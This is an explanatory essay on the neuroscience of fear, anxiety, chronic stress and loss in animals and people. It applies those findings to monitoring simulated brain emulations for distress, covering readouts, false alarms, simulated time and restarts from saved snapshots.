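Tests of potential threat mostly rely on an animal's reluctance to enter exposed places. The elevated plus maze is a raised, plus-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Mice and rats stay mostly in the walled arms but sometimes explore the open ones. A drug that relieves anxiety increases the time they spend on the open arms. The light–dark box works similarly, with a bright compartment in place of the open arms. Neither test hurts the animal or shows it a predator.

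The mice that had lost their hypothalamic neurons spent more time in the open arms, on the light side of the box and in the centre of an arena with an unfamiliar object. They moved at normal speed, so they weren't just more active. This suggests that fear and anxiety share some neural circuitry. However, there were only five to seven mice per group, and Kunwar and colleagues had shocked all of them three days earlier to raise their anxiety enough for a reduction to show. An earlier experiment that temporarily silenced the same neurons found an effect only on defence against a predator. Kunwar and colleagues think killing the neurons was more thorough than silencing them, but accept that it might have damaged neighbouring cells.

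People need a different test, because standing on a platform makes few adults anxious. One common task has three conditions: no shock, predictable shock and unpredictable shock. In the predictable condition, shocks come only while a particular cue is on the screen. In the unpredictable condition, they can come at any time, so the cue doesn't help predict them. Researchers play sudden bursts of noise throughout and measure how hard the person blinks. Fear shows up as stronger blinks during the cue in the predictable condition, and anxiety as stronger blinks between cues in the unpredictable one.

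The task would need some changes for a human emulation without nociception. An emulated person who remembers what electric shocks feel like would probably worry about them at first, then stop after receiving one and feeling nothing, so a scream in the headphones would be a better threat.

### The amygdala and the bed nucleus

According to the workshop proceedings published by NIMH, animal studies link acute threat to output from the amygdala and potential threat to activation of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small neighbouring region with similar connections. The 2011 matrix lists the bed nucleus as the only circuit for potential threat. If this division were correct, we could monitor an emulation simply by watching the amygdala for fear and the bed nucleus for anxiety.

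Some evidence supports the distinction between acute and potential threat. Goode, Ressler and colleagues (2019), in *Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis regulates fear to unpredictable threat signals*, temporarily inactivated the bed nucleus in rats. The rats froze less to cues that poorly predicted when a shock would come, such as a cue that followed the shock. They still froze to cues that came before the shock, even when the shock's strength varied. The bed nucleus therefore seems to be involved when the timing of a threat is uncertain, rather than in uncertainty generally. In people, Pedersen, Muftuler and Larson (2019), in *A high-resolution fMRI investigation of BNST and centromedial amygdala activity*, found that the bed nucleus responded more to whole blocks of unpleasant pictures than to the individual pictures, and that the centromedial amygdala did not. But the study had only 28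 participants, so its failure to find this effect in the amygdala is weak evidence that the amygdala behaves differently.

The main challenge comes from *Anxiety and the Neurobiology of Temporally Uncertain Threat Anticipation*, in which Hur, Smith and colleagues (2020) scanned 99 young adults during a task called the Maryland Threat Countdown. On some trials, volunteers watched numbers count down for 18.75 seconds and then always got an electric shock, a gruesome photograph and a matching sound such as a scream. On others, the numbers came in random order and the wait varied between 8.75 and 30 seconds, so volunteers knew something nasty was coming but not when. Control trials ended in harmless versions of the same events. Both kinds of threat activated the same set of regions, including the amygdala, the bed nucleus and the periaqueductal grey. Parts of the frontal cortex responded more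 to uncertain timing, but the responses of the bed nucleus and the upper amygdala were statistically indistinguishable from each other.

Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, repeated the comparison with 295 people. The supposed division of labour predicts that uncertainty raises activity in the bed nucleus relative to the amygdala. It did so in 49.5% of participants, about what chance would give. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.07. This means the data were about 14 times more probable if the two regions responded alike than if they differed.

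This is strong evidence, but the three papers share many of their participants. The 99 people in the first study are among the 220 in Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025), *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, and those 220 make up most of the 295. The other 75 were tobacco smokers who did the same task in the same scanner. A more important limitation for the NIMH construct is that the shock always came and only its timing was uncertain. Potential threat also covers harm that is unlikely and may never arrive, as for a mouse in an open field where no hawk appears, and the countdown task doesn't test this.

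A brain scan also averages over many thousands of neurons. Both regions contain a mix of cells that promote anxiety and cells that reduce it, so the two could produce the same average and still do different things. Didier and colleagues don't claim that the regions are interchangeable. The bed nucleus responded more strongly than the amygdala to both kinds of threat, and in monkeys its activity is more closely related to inherited differences in anxiety, while the amygdala's is more closely related to early experience. They also cite an experiment in mice in which the connection from the amygdala to the bed nucleus was necessary for defence against threats with uncertain timing. That result is hard to reconcile with two separate systems, but it fits Goode and colleagues' finding that the bed nucleus matters when a warning poorly predicts the timing of a threat.

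The amygdala and the bed nucleus probably both take part in both fear and anxiety, with any clean division being at the level of cell types or connections. A monitor that tracked only the amygdala would therefore mislabel a good deal of anxiety as fear, and one that tracked only the bed nucleus would mislabel fear as anxiety. This is tolerable if the monitor only needs to detect that something is wrong, but it becomes a problem when staff use the label to choose a response. For example, they might search for a predator in the simulated arena when the trigger is the bright light.

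Timing may distinguish fear from anxiety better than location in the brain does. Cornwell and colleagues divided the waiting period into thirds. When the timing of the shock was uncertain, activity in the shared circuit stayed raised. With a countdown, it fell in the middle third and surged just before the shock. They then used the common pattern from the experiment with four kinds of unpleasant stimulus to estimate the volunteers' distress from moment to moment. Estimated distress followed the same course, with none detected in the middle third of the countdown. A monitor that checked an emulation only at that point would miss the distress that surges a few seconds later.

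### Triggers that an emulation might meet by accident

The triggers below are inferences from the animal experiments.

Most accidental causes of acute fear would be faults in the simulated world. An object that loads overhead at the wrong scale, or a dark patch that spreads across the upper visual field as simulated light receptors fail, could look much like a looming disc. If the software places the body slightly above the floor at the start of a run, the animal's first experience is of falling. Switching on all the senses at once could act like a sudden loud noise, and this effect is worse for an emulation of a mouse with a history of shocks. A brainstem that includes carbon dioxide sensors needs realistic input from them. A default value that signals suffocation might cause panic for as long as the emulation runs, with no visible cause in the environment.

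The effect of a complete loss of vision is harder to predict. Darkness suits mice but makes people uneasy, so a loss that barely troubles an emulated mouse might frighten an emulated human. Brief visual dropouts at random intervals, or irregular delays between a movement and its visible result, are more likely to cause anxiety in both, because unpredictable timing kept the threat circuit active in the countdown task.

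The most likely trigger is the ordinary way to start an experiment. A researcher who puts an emulated mouse in a bright, empty and unfamiliar arena has unintentionally recreated a standard anxiety test. If the laboratory restarts 1,000 copies from that point 20 times a day, it produces 20,000 such starts daily. In most cases, the laboratory can easily avoid this by taking the starting snapshot once the mouse has settled in a dim nest box and letting it walk into the arena when it chooses. Researchers studying the first reaction to a new place can't do this, but they could at least use fewer copies.

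### Readouts and their false alarms

This table lists the false alarms that seem most likely given the biology, and a real emulation would no doubt produce others.

| Readout | Construct | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in speed | Acute threat | A dozing mouse gets up | Fear in very young animals |
| Stillness | Acute threat | Rest, or a broken link between brain and body | Flight |
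| Activity of the hypothalamic defence neurons | Both | Feeding | Looming shadows |
| Periaqueductal grey activity | Acute threat and panic | Calling, or changes in breathing | States that stay in the forebrain |
| Breaking off a meal or mating | Both | Fullness, or an interesting noise | Threats that arrive while the animal is idle |
| Keeping to walls and closed spaces | Potential threat | Poor vision or a preference for corners | Anxiety in an arena with nowhere exposed |
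| Lasting activity in the amygdala and bed nucleus | Potential threat | Waiting for food | The surge just before a certain harm |

Speed is the easiest of these to compute. In the work on midbrain escape and freezing circuits, researchers filmed 58 mice under a looming disc and scored each with an index,

$$I = \log_{10}\frac{\text{peak speed during the disc}}{\text{average speed before it}}$$

A mouse that goes from 5 to 50 centimetres per second scores 1. A second index uses the average speed afterwards, so a mouse that runs and then freezes has a positive score followed by a negative one. The score is misleading when the baseline speed, its denominator, is very low. A dozing mouse that moves at 0.1 centimetres per second and then gets up and walks at 5 scores 1.7, well above the mouse that fled. The monitor therefore needs a minimum baseline speed, or a second measure such as whether the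 animal ran towards shelter. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, used software to score defensive behaviour in living mice, so existing tools could provide much of this part of the monitor.

The age of the source animal matters too. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 16-day-old mice did not run from a looming disc, although four of the 12 froze at least some of the time. A flight detector calibrated on adults would detect almost no fear in an emulation of a mouse that young.

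An animal may be still for several reasons. A mouse freezes when it detects a predator at a distance, while an animal that has already been caught may go limp, a last defence called tonic immobility. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* places the two responses at opposite ends of the encounter. In an emulation, stillness could also mean that commands from the brain have stopped reaching the simulated muscles. Comparing the commands with the movement would expose that fault. Heart rate helps to distinguish freezing from rest because the heart slows during freezing, as *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* explains, so an alarm set to detect a racing heart would miss it.

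The hypothalamic neurons seem a promising readout because of the effects Kunwar and colleagues produced by switching them on, but a change in their activity could reflect feeding more than a predator. *Modulation of SF1 Neuron Activity* (Viskaitis, Irvine and colleagues, 2017) links the same cell type to the control of feeding as well as to emotional states. Whether the animal breaks off a meal is a good companion measure. Kunwar and colleagues consider the sudden interruption of feeding or mating to be often the most sensitive sign that an animal perceives a threat, and it can be observed without access to the brain.

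The readout for potential threat is lasting activity in the amygdala and bed nucleus, but none of the countdown trials behind it ended in a reward. Didier and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents strong conclusions about whether the response is specific to bad outcomes. The same circuit might stay active in a mouse waiting for food. Researchers should test this in the source animal, with food at unpredictable times, before anyone relies on the readout.

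A human emulation could also rate its own anxiety, and the pattern that Cornwell and colleagues used could estimate its anxiety between ratings. *A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* describes a pattern meant to capture anxious waiting more directly. Either pattern could give a false alarm when someone is working hard to stay calm, since the frontal regions that respond to uncertain threat also help to regulate distress. Measuring blinks after bursts of noise is a more established method than either, but it requires startling the emulation repeatedly.

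## Sustained threat: chronic stress

Fear and anxiety usually appear within seconds or minutes of their trigger, but sustained threat requires weeks to months of exposure, and by definition its effects outlast the threat. A monitor can therefore miss it by recording hundreds of short episodes without adding them up, or by starting after the threat has gone, when the trigger log is empty but the animal is still in a bad state.

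### Whether duration makes a separate construct

The 2011 workshop suspected that sustained threat might be only prolonged fear or anxiety. In that case, the same circuits would switch on repeatedly until they, and the hormones they control, stopped working normally. Brain changes persuaded the group to keep the construct, and NIMH's proceedings give the example of a nucleus near the midline of the thalamus, which the matrix lists as distinguishing acute from sustained threat. The participants also noted that the matrix can't show how a response develops over time, which is a drawback for a construct defined by its duration.

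Drug effects are another reason to keep sustained threat separate from anxiety. *Principles for developing animal models of military PTSD* reports that mice repeatedly attacked by other mice have some symptoms that last at least six months. Long courses of standard antidepressants partly reverse these symptoms in some animals, but single doses don't, and neither do anxiety drugs. If the state were only long-lasting anxiety, we would expect anxiety drugs to help. The argument isn't conclusive, because prolonged anxiety might change the brain until those drugs no longer work. Either way, a simulated dose of an anxiety drug is a poor test of a readout for sustained threat.

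### Ten days with an aggressor

The 2011 matrix lists no paradigm for sustained threat, but chronic social defeat is an obvious candidate. Many laboratories follow *A standardized protocol for repeated social defeat stress in mice* (Golden, Covington and colleagues, 2011). A male mouse spends five to ten minutes in the cage of a larger, aggressive male, which attacks him. A clear perforated divider then separates the two for the rest of the day, so the defeated mouse can still see, hear and smell his attacker. He meets a new aggressor each day for ten days. Ten days is short for a construct defined by weeks to months, but the lasting effects fit the definition well.

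Researchers then give the mouse a social interaction test. He explores an arena with an empty mesh enclosure for 150 seconds, and again with an unfamiliar mouse of the aggressor's strain inside it. The result is a ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{time near the enclosure when occupied}}{\text{time near the enclosure when empty}}$$

A mouse that spends 45 seconds near the occupied enclosure and 60 near the empty one scores 0.75. Researchers usually call mice that score below 1 susceptible and the rest resilient.

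The share of susceptible mice varies a lot. *Activation of protein kinase A in the amygdala modulates anxiety-like behaviors* reports 68 of 123 (55%), while *Stress-induced alterations of mesocortical and mesolimbic dopaminergic pathways* reports 70% of males and 55% of females. In *Comparative analysis of procedural variations in the social defeat stress paradigm*, Shoji and Miyakawa (2026) compared four versions of the protocol and found that between 53% and 88% of mice were susceptible. The two versions at these extremes were nearly identical, both using ten-minute attacks with the aggressor housed next to the mouse between attacks. The main difference was that the mice in the 88% group had lived alone for a week beforehand. The groups had only 19 and 24 mice, so chance may explain part of the gap.

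These mice come from an inbred strain, so genetic differences explain little of why some are susceptible and others are resilient. But a thousand copies of one emulated mouse share much more than genes. Most would probably respond to the stress in the same way, rather than splitting into 600 susceptible and 400 resilient animals. A laboratory that relied on the strain's average could be badly wrong about its own emulation.

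The interaction test also misclassifies some mice. Many of Shoji and Miyakawa's control mice had low ratios although they had not been attacked, perhaps because of the bright arena or the daily change of neighbour. Some of the resilient mice moved around an open arena less than controls did, so a normal ratio doesn't rule out an effect. The defeated mice showed no fall in their preference for sugar water and no overall increase in immobility when placed in water or hung by the tail, although other laboratories have reported all three effects. For an emulation, the safest approach is to compare its ratios before and after the exposure, and to measure movement in an open arena as well.

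### Whether defeat works without pain

Bites hurt, so an emulation without nociception would lose part of what makes defeat stressful. But *Animal models of major depression* describes female mice that witnessed another mouse's defeat but were not attacked themselves. They later drank less sugar water relative to plain water, gave up struggling sooner when hung by the tail, and had more stress hormone in their blood.

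Shoji and Miyakawa's results suggest the same, though less clearly. Susceptible mice that lived beside their aggressor between attacks moved less and avoided the centre of an open arena more than those that returned to their own cages. But the mice that returned also had cage mates, which may have helped them. A better test would expose mice with blocked pain pathways to the full ten days. Until someone does that, it seems prudent to assume that a mouse emulation without pain can still enter this state.

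### What changes in the brain

For sustained threat, NIMH's matrix lists neurons with fewer branches in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, more microglia (the brain's immune cells), and abnormal reactions in the amygdala. *Animal models for the study of depressive disorder* adds that defeated animals produce fewer new neurons and have a smaller hippocampus. According to *Animal models of major depression*, defeat disturbs the prefrontal cortex, and this raises activity in the amygdala.

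These changes suggest using amygdala activity that stays high for days, when the log records no threat, as a readout. They also make the readout harder to calibrate. Training it on healthy animals relies on a given neuron's firing keeping the same meaning, but a neuron that has lost branches receives different inputs. The training data should therefore include animals that have already gone through chronic stress.

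### Learned helplessness

A defeated mouse can't leave the aggressor's cage, and researchers have long studied lack of control in its own right. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not stop them. The researchers then put both groups, and a third that had received no shocks, in a box where the dogs could end a shock by jumping a low barrier. Only the second group failed to learn this.

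In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed the explanations, including their own, that the dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered. Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed this explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluding that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events and that what an animal learns is that it has control.

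*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, most of it from male rats that could or couldn't stop a shock by turning a wheel. Shocks excite serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem. These neurons release serotonin in the amygdala, where it increases fear, and in the periaqueductal grey, where it inhibits escape. If turning the wheel stops the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the raphe neurons.

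Two experiments separated this prefrontal activity from actual control. When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex during escapable shocks, the rats turned the wheel as well as usual but later behaved as if the shocks had been inescapable. When they activated it during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally. In an emulation, staff could in principle use the second method to protect an animal from a stressor they can't remove. Activating the prefrontal cortex without the stressor gave no lasting protection, so staff would need to activate it while the stressor was present.

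Giving the animal real control is simpler and can have broad effects. In male rats, one experience of escapable shock prevented the behavioural effects of social defeat a week later. Control didn't protect females in this way. They learned as well as males to turn the wheel that stopped the shock, but apparently through a brain system for habits that doesn't quieten the raphe.

Some members of the 2011 workshop thought that helplessness had a well-defined circuit, but most doubted that anyone could distinguish it in people from a general stress response, so the workshop did not make it a construct. The matrix lists helpless behaviour under sustained threat, but it fits poorly there because the effects of inescapable shock last only two or three days in the animals that Baratta and colleagues describe. The effects seem to last that long because a receptor that normally restrains the raphe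 neurons becomes less sensitive for about the same time.

Helplessness doesn't depend on pain either. Researchers produced the same behaviour in rats by activating the raphe neurons with a drug, without shock. Experiments with people in the 1970s used uncontrollable noise and unsolvable anagrams. A badly designed virtual world could be enough to cause helplessness if nothing the emulation did affected an unpleasant sound.

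### The stress hormone axis

The body's main hormonal response to stress runs through the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal (HPA) axis. The hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which releases ACTH into the blood, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands release cortisol (corticosterone in mice and rats). Cortisol acts on the brain and, among other things, reduces further cortisol release. A brief threat can activate the axis, but weeks of repeated activation can disrupt its regulation.

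It was among the elements that researchers nominated most often before the workshop. At the workshop, participants discussed its response to positive events, and some questioned whether it was a neural circuit at all, because much of it lies outside the brain. They kept it because of its importance, but suggested listing it in the matrices for both the positive and negative domains.

The hormone also seems to be a poor guide to which negative experiences do lasting harm. Baratta and colleagues report that escapable and inescapable shocks raise it equally and for equally long, though only inescapable shocks make male rats helpless. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes raised corticosterone across the groups in defeat experiments, not just in susceptible mice. The difference may lie in how the brain responds to the hormone. *Differential GR Expression and Translocation in the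 Hippocampus Mediates Susceptibility vs. Resilience* links susceptibility to the hormone's receptors in the hippocampus, including their movement into the cell nucleus. A high simulated cortisol level in an emulation would be a reason to look more closely, but not enough by itself to justify alarm.

### A brain signal after mistakes

The matrix's other physiological measure for sustained threat is the error-related negativity. This is a dip in scalp voltage that appears within a tenth of a second of a mistake and seems to come mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex. Its place here is odd because the matrix also lists it under two constructs outside the negative domain, which cover performance monitoring and learning from reward.

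Weinberg, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Error-related negativity (ERN) and sustained threat*, partly defend listing the ERN under this construct. They argue that the signal's size reflects how threatening a person finds mistakes. But they suggest that internal and external threats may need separate constructs, because mistakes are internal threats and the matrix covers only external ones.

They recorded the signal in 515 girls aged about 13 to 15 who had never had depression, while the girls judged the direction of arrows on a screen. The signal was larger in girls who did more checking, such as going back to see whether a door was locked, but only among the older girls. It was smaller in girls with more depressive symptoms. Age, checking and depressive symptoms together explained only 3% of the variation in the signal.

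These results cast doubt on using the signal to monitor chronic stress. Sustained threat can involve both anxiety and a loss of pleasure, which have opposite effects on the signal, so the effects could cancel out in an emulation that had both. The study also measured the girls' symptoms, not how much prolonged threat they had faced. Finally, the signal is fairly stable within a person and partly inherited, so it may reflect the source brain's temperament more than its experience over the last two months.

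### What an emulation needs to enter this state

Some known effects of chronic stress depend on three features that a basic network model may lack. The first is plasticity. Without it, connections can't weaken, branches can't shrink and receptors can't change their sensitivity, so stress has few ways to have lasting effects. The second is slow chemistry. *Resilience in mental health* describes a prolonged rise in corticosterone and a prolonged fall in orexin signalling after defeat, and a model with only fast signals between neurons can represent neither. The third is change inside the cell. *Repeated Social Defeat Stress Induces HMGB1 Nuclear Export in Prefrontal Neurons* traces social avoidance in mice to a protein that leaves the nucleus of prefrontal neurons.

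A model with fixed synapses may be unable to develop the changes that define sustained threat. It might still develop the receptor change behind helplessness, because that change happens within the raphe neurons and a builder could model it while leaving every connection fixed. The model could also be afraid on each of ten days, even if the fear left no lasting change.

Removing plasticity also removes protection against later stress. When researchers blocked the production of new proteins in the prefrontal cortex of rats that had just learned to stop the shocks, having control still helped the rats immediately but didn't protect them against later inescapable shocks. An emulation without plasticity might therefore respond to its hundredth stressful day exactly as it did to its first, without lasting damage or resilience.

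### Simulated time

An emulation can run faster than a living brain. At 100 times real speed, ten days of defeat pass in 2.4 hours and eight weeks in about 13.4 hours, so an emulated mouse could develop chronic stress overnight. If staff leave it running from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the mouse goes through almost nine months in 63 hours.

Checks must therefore follow simulated time. Checking a mouse running at this speed once per simulated day means checking every 14.4 minutes, which only software can keep up. A jammed feeder or a stuck alarm sound that takes an hour to fix lasts more than four days for the mouse. In an emulation running at a hundredth of real speed, ten simulated days take nearly three years, so an experiment may never run long enough for the animal to become chronically stressed, or to recover if it already was.

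### Snapshots taken after stress

An emulation can also start out stressed. If a laboratory saves an emulated mouse after a defeat experiment and uses the file as the starting point for other work, every copy begins with whatever changes the file contains, although no copy has met an aggressor. As with inherited fears, copies with fixed synapses may be unable to lose these changes.

Restarting an emulation from the same snapshot can keep a short-lived state going indefinitely. The effects of inescapable shock fade within about three days in a rat that goes on living. If a laboratory starts 1,000 copies from a snapshot of a rat in this state, runs each for one simulated day, and does this 30 times, it produces 30,000 rat-days in that state and no recoveries. Letting one copy live undisturbed for a week, then starting the others from a new snapshot of it, could avoid nearly all of those days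 in that state.

The same applies to the brain scan, which is in effect the first snapshot. If the source mouse spent its last weeks alone or next to an aggressive neighbour, every emulation built from the scan may inherit the effects. The laboratory should record the animal's housing and test its social behaviour before the scan.

### A running total of exposure

A monitor for sustained threat has to add up threats over time while allowing old ones to fade. The simplest way to do this is with a leaky total,

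$$\frac{dS}{dt} = x(t) - \frac{S}{\tau}$$

where $x(t)$ is a readout of fear or anxiety, scaled so that 0 is calm and 1 is an attack, and $t$ is simulated time. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the total fades. With no new threat, $S$ falls to 37% of its value after a time $\tau$. This score is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it in an animal.

The table shows why $\tau$ matters. It gives $S$ in minutes of full-strength threat, and for simplicity counts only the attacks themselves.

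| Situation | $\tau$ = 2 days | $\tau$ = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| After three 5-minute attacks in one day | 15 | 15 |
| After ten daily 10-minute attacks | 25 | 86 |
| Two weeks after the last of those ten | 0.02 | 54 |
| After ten 10-minute attacks a week apart | 10 | 43 |

Existing experiments put rough limits on the alarm threshold. *The BDNF-TrkB Pathway Acts Through Nucleus Accumbens D2 Expressing Neurons* describes the one-day schedule in the first row, which does not make normal mice avoid other mice. The ten-day schedule often does. The threshold should therefore be above 15 and below the score in the second row, which is a narrow range if $\tau$ is 2 days.

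To set $\tau$, researchers would have to vary the gap between attacks in the source species. If ten weekly attacks make mice avoid other mice, a $\tau$ of 2 days is too short, because the score never rises above about 10. Researchers would also need to test separate groups at different intervals after the last attack to find out how long each effect lasts. These durations will probably differ, since some symptoms of defeat last six months and helplessness lasts two or three days. A monitor might therefore need several totals with different values of $\tau$.

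Setting the zero point of $x$ requires just as much care. If the readout stays at 0.01 in a calm mouse and $\tau$ is 30 days, $S$ rises towards 432 minutes, five times the score after ten days of defeat. The value assigned to the hours beside the aggressor matters for the same reason. Even at 0.01, those hours add about 14 minutes a day, more than the attack does.

Each copy must inherit the score of its snapshot, since resetting it to zero would hide the copy's earlier exposure. But $S$ measures exposure rather than its effect, so a resilient mouse gets the same score as a susceptible one after the same ten days. When the score passes the threshold, the monitor should stop the exposure and run a social interaction test to determine whether the mouse is susceptible or resilient.

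## Loss: separation, grief and deprivation

Moving a defeated mouse to its own cage ends the threat, but it also separates the mouse from all other mice, which is a loss in NIMH's sense. NIMH still uses the broad 2011 definition of *Loss*, which covers shelter, status and control over one's own behaviour as well as companions. The workshop group's working list also included food, but the final wording leaves it out.

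According to NIMH's proceedings, the group thought the sustained response to loss might be called depression rather than grief. It set no duration for either, although it gave "weeks to months" for sustained threat. Someone monitoring an emulation would have to determine the boundary between them from the source species.

### Weak official measures

The 2011 matrix lists no paradigms, or experiments that would trigger the construct, for loss. It has two self-report entries, hopelessness and a change in how people explain events to themselves. Most of the behaviours it lists are symptoms of human depression, such as guilt, rumination and morbid thoughts. Crying and withdrawal are among the few that an observer could look for in a mouse.

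The circuit entries are vague. NIMH lists *Reward circuitry* only as "dysregulated", without a region or direction, and *vmPFC*, part of the prefrontal cortex, as "decreased". Some behaviour entries are also vague. In *Loss of drive*, for example, the drive could be sleep, appetite or libido.

The row also describes the lasting response to loss much better than the first hours of a separation. It omits opioids, the periaqueductal grey, the dorsal raphe nucleus and the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, all of which animal experiments have linked to being separated or alone. A readout for loss would have to draw mostly on those experiments rather than on the matrix.

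### From crying to silence

*On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that infant monkeys taken from their mothers often go through two phases. In the first, called protest, the infant moves around and calls. In the second, despair, it goes quiet, huddles and clasps itself. It still reacts quickly if someone offers it food, so despair isn't exhaustion. In squirrel monkeys, cortisol kept rising as the calls decreased. Counting only calls would therefore wrongly suggest that the infant was recovering.

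Separated infants protest for longer in an unfamiliar place than in their home cage. One explanation is that a lost infant does better to search, while one whose mother may come back does better to wait. An emulated infant in a copy of its home cage might therefore call very little, even though it has lost as much as one moved somewhere unfamiliar.

Only about a quarter of infants show the full pattern, and the reaction depends partly on whether another female can substitute for the mother. Bonnet macaque infants grow up among several "aunts" and rarely reach despair, because they turn to another female. Pigtail macaque mothers are possessive, and their infants often become severely depressed. Adoption by a familiar female didn't help a pigtail infant that had no earlier attachment to her.

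Much of what we know about the chemistry of the calls comes from Jaak Panksepp, who founded affective neuroscience. He noticed that opioid withdrawal resembles the distress of a broken relationship, and guessed that the brain's own opioids calm a separated animal (Davis and Montag, 2019, *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*). In *The biology of social attachments* (1978), he and his colleagues gave isolated puppies 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams of morphine per kilogram. The puppies cried much less and were less agitated, without any gross change in their other behaviour. Herman and Panksepp (1978), in *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment*, found that low doses of morphine also reduced the calls of infant guinea pigs.

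Blocking the opioid system can increase crying, as Panksepp, Herman and Vilberg (1980) report in *Endogenous opioids and social behavior*. Chicks cry less in a group than alone, and *Opioid blockade and social comfort in chicks* (1980) found that the opioid blocker naloxone increased crying more in grouped chicks than in solitary ones. We would expect this if company comforts chicks partly by releasing opioids. But two drugs that block other transmitters had similar effects, so opioids are probably not the whole explanation.

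Panksepp's laboratory also mapped the places in the guinea pig brain where electrical stimulation produces distress calls. *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* lists three such sites in animals: the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsomedial thalamus and the periaqueductal grey. *Communication calls produced by electrical stimulation of four structures* adds that several structures contribute to any one call, and that the early mappers sometimes lacked the equipment to analyse the sounds objectively. Stimulation near the end of the pathway might produce the call without the distress.

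Davis and Montag argue that the basic emotions arise below the cortex. If they are right, leaving the cortex out of an emulation would not prevent separation distress. But their evidence from rats without a cortex is mostly about play, maternal care and defence, and little of it is about separation.

### Losing a partner

Adults can also respond to the loss of one particular individual. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which is unusual among rodents. In *The CRF System Mediates Increased Passive Stress-Coping Behavior* (2009), Bosch, Nair and colleagues separated some males from their female partner and others from a brother. The separations lasted three to five days, according to *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin*, a review of partner loss. Males that had lost their partner floated passively for longer when put in water, and they had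 higher corticosterone and larger adrenal glands. Losing a brother did not have these effects, so being housed alone can't explain them.

The hypothalamus starts the hormonal stress response by releasing corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). When Bosch and colleagues blocked CRF receptors during the separation, the males no longer floated more, but their attachment remained, as they still preferred their own partner. Bonding also raised CRF production in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, whether or not the male later lost his partner. An emulation of a bonded vole might therefore be primed for this response to loss from its first time step.

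The later *Oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens shell reverses CRFR2-evoked passive stress-coping*, by Bosch, Dabrowska and colleagues, traced the effect to weakened oxytocin signalling in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, after partner loss. Supplying oxytocin there stopped the extra floating, while reducing the region's oxytocin receptors made males float more even when they still lived with their partner. Floating alone is therefore poor evidence of loss, since a badly modelled oxytocin system could produce it in an emulated vole that still has its partner.

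Voles seem to adapt to separation from a partner. In *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding*, males with no chance to form a new bond kept the old one for at least four weeks, while the pattern of gene activity that went with it faded. After four weeks apart, males can bond with a new female. Wild baboons that lost a close relative had raised stress hormones for about a month. A month might be a reasonable first guess at how long grief lasts in both species, though stress hormones and bonds need not change at the same rate.

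Zebra finches' corticosterone rises when they lose their mate. It returned to normal within 48 hours of a reunion, but a new bird of the opposite sex didn't lower it, at least over a few days.

### Neurons that respond to being alone

Two groups of researchers have looked for neurons that respond to isolation itself. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which also contains the serotonin neurons involved in helplessness. In male mice, 24 hours alone strengthened the excitatory synapses onto these dopamine neurons. Moving a whole group to a new cage did not strengthen them, and isolation did not strengthen the synapses onto the dopamine neurons best known for their role in reward.

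The researchers then controlled the neurons with light. Activating them made group-housed mice spend more time near another mouse. But when no other mouse was present, the mice avoided the side of the chamber where the light came on. Silencing the neurons made mice that had been alone for a day less interested in company, but had no effect on group-housed mice. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive mice to seek company because being without it is unpleasant. The effects were larger in dominant mice, though some of these comparisons used only 11 animals.

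Dorsal raphe dopamine neurons are awkward to monitor. In isolated mice, their activity jumped at the first contact with another mouse, so an alarm based on activity would go off when company arrived. The strength of their synapses would be a better measure, and it can be read directly from an emulation, but only if the model includes plasticity. The neurons may also have more than one function. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes one connection to the amygdala that promotes sociability and another that regulates the negative state. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (Lee, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) divides the state between connections in a similar way.

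Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) provide the more promising readout in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They housed female mice alone for up to five days and measured how much time each spent with a former cagemate during a ten-minute reunion. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, up to about day five. One hour together was enough to offset the effect of five days of isolation.

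Recordings with a miniature microscope revealed two populations of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus of the mouse hypothalamus. "Isolation neurons" were active while the mouse was alone, stopped firing soon after a cagemate arrived, and became active again when it left. "Reunion neurons" showed the reverse pattern. They connect directly to the isolation neurons, and most of them probably inhibit those neurons. Food, a pup, an unfamiliar female of another strain and being hung by the tail did not reproduce the pattern. Mice avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons, and they sought less contact during a reunion if these neurons had been silenced beforehand.

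Isolated mice were no more anxious than group-housed ones in an open arena or on the elevated plus maze. A laboratory that monitored its emulation only for potential threat could therefore miss this state.

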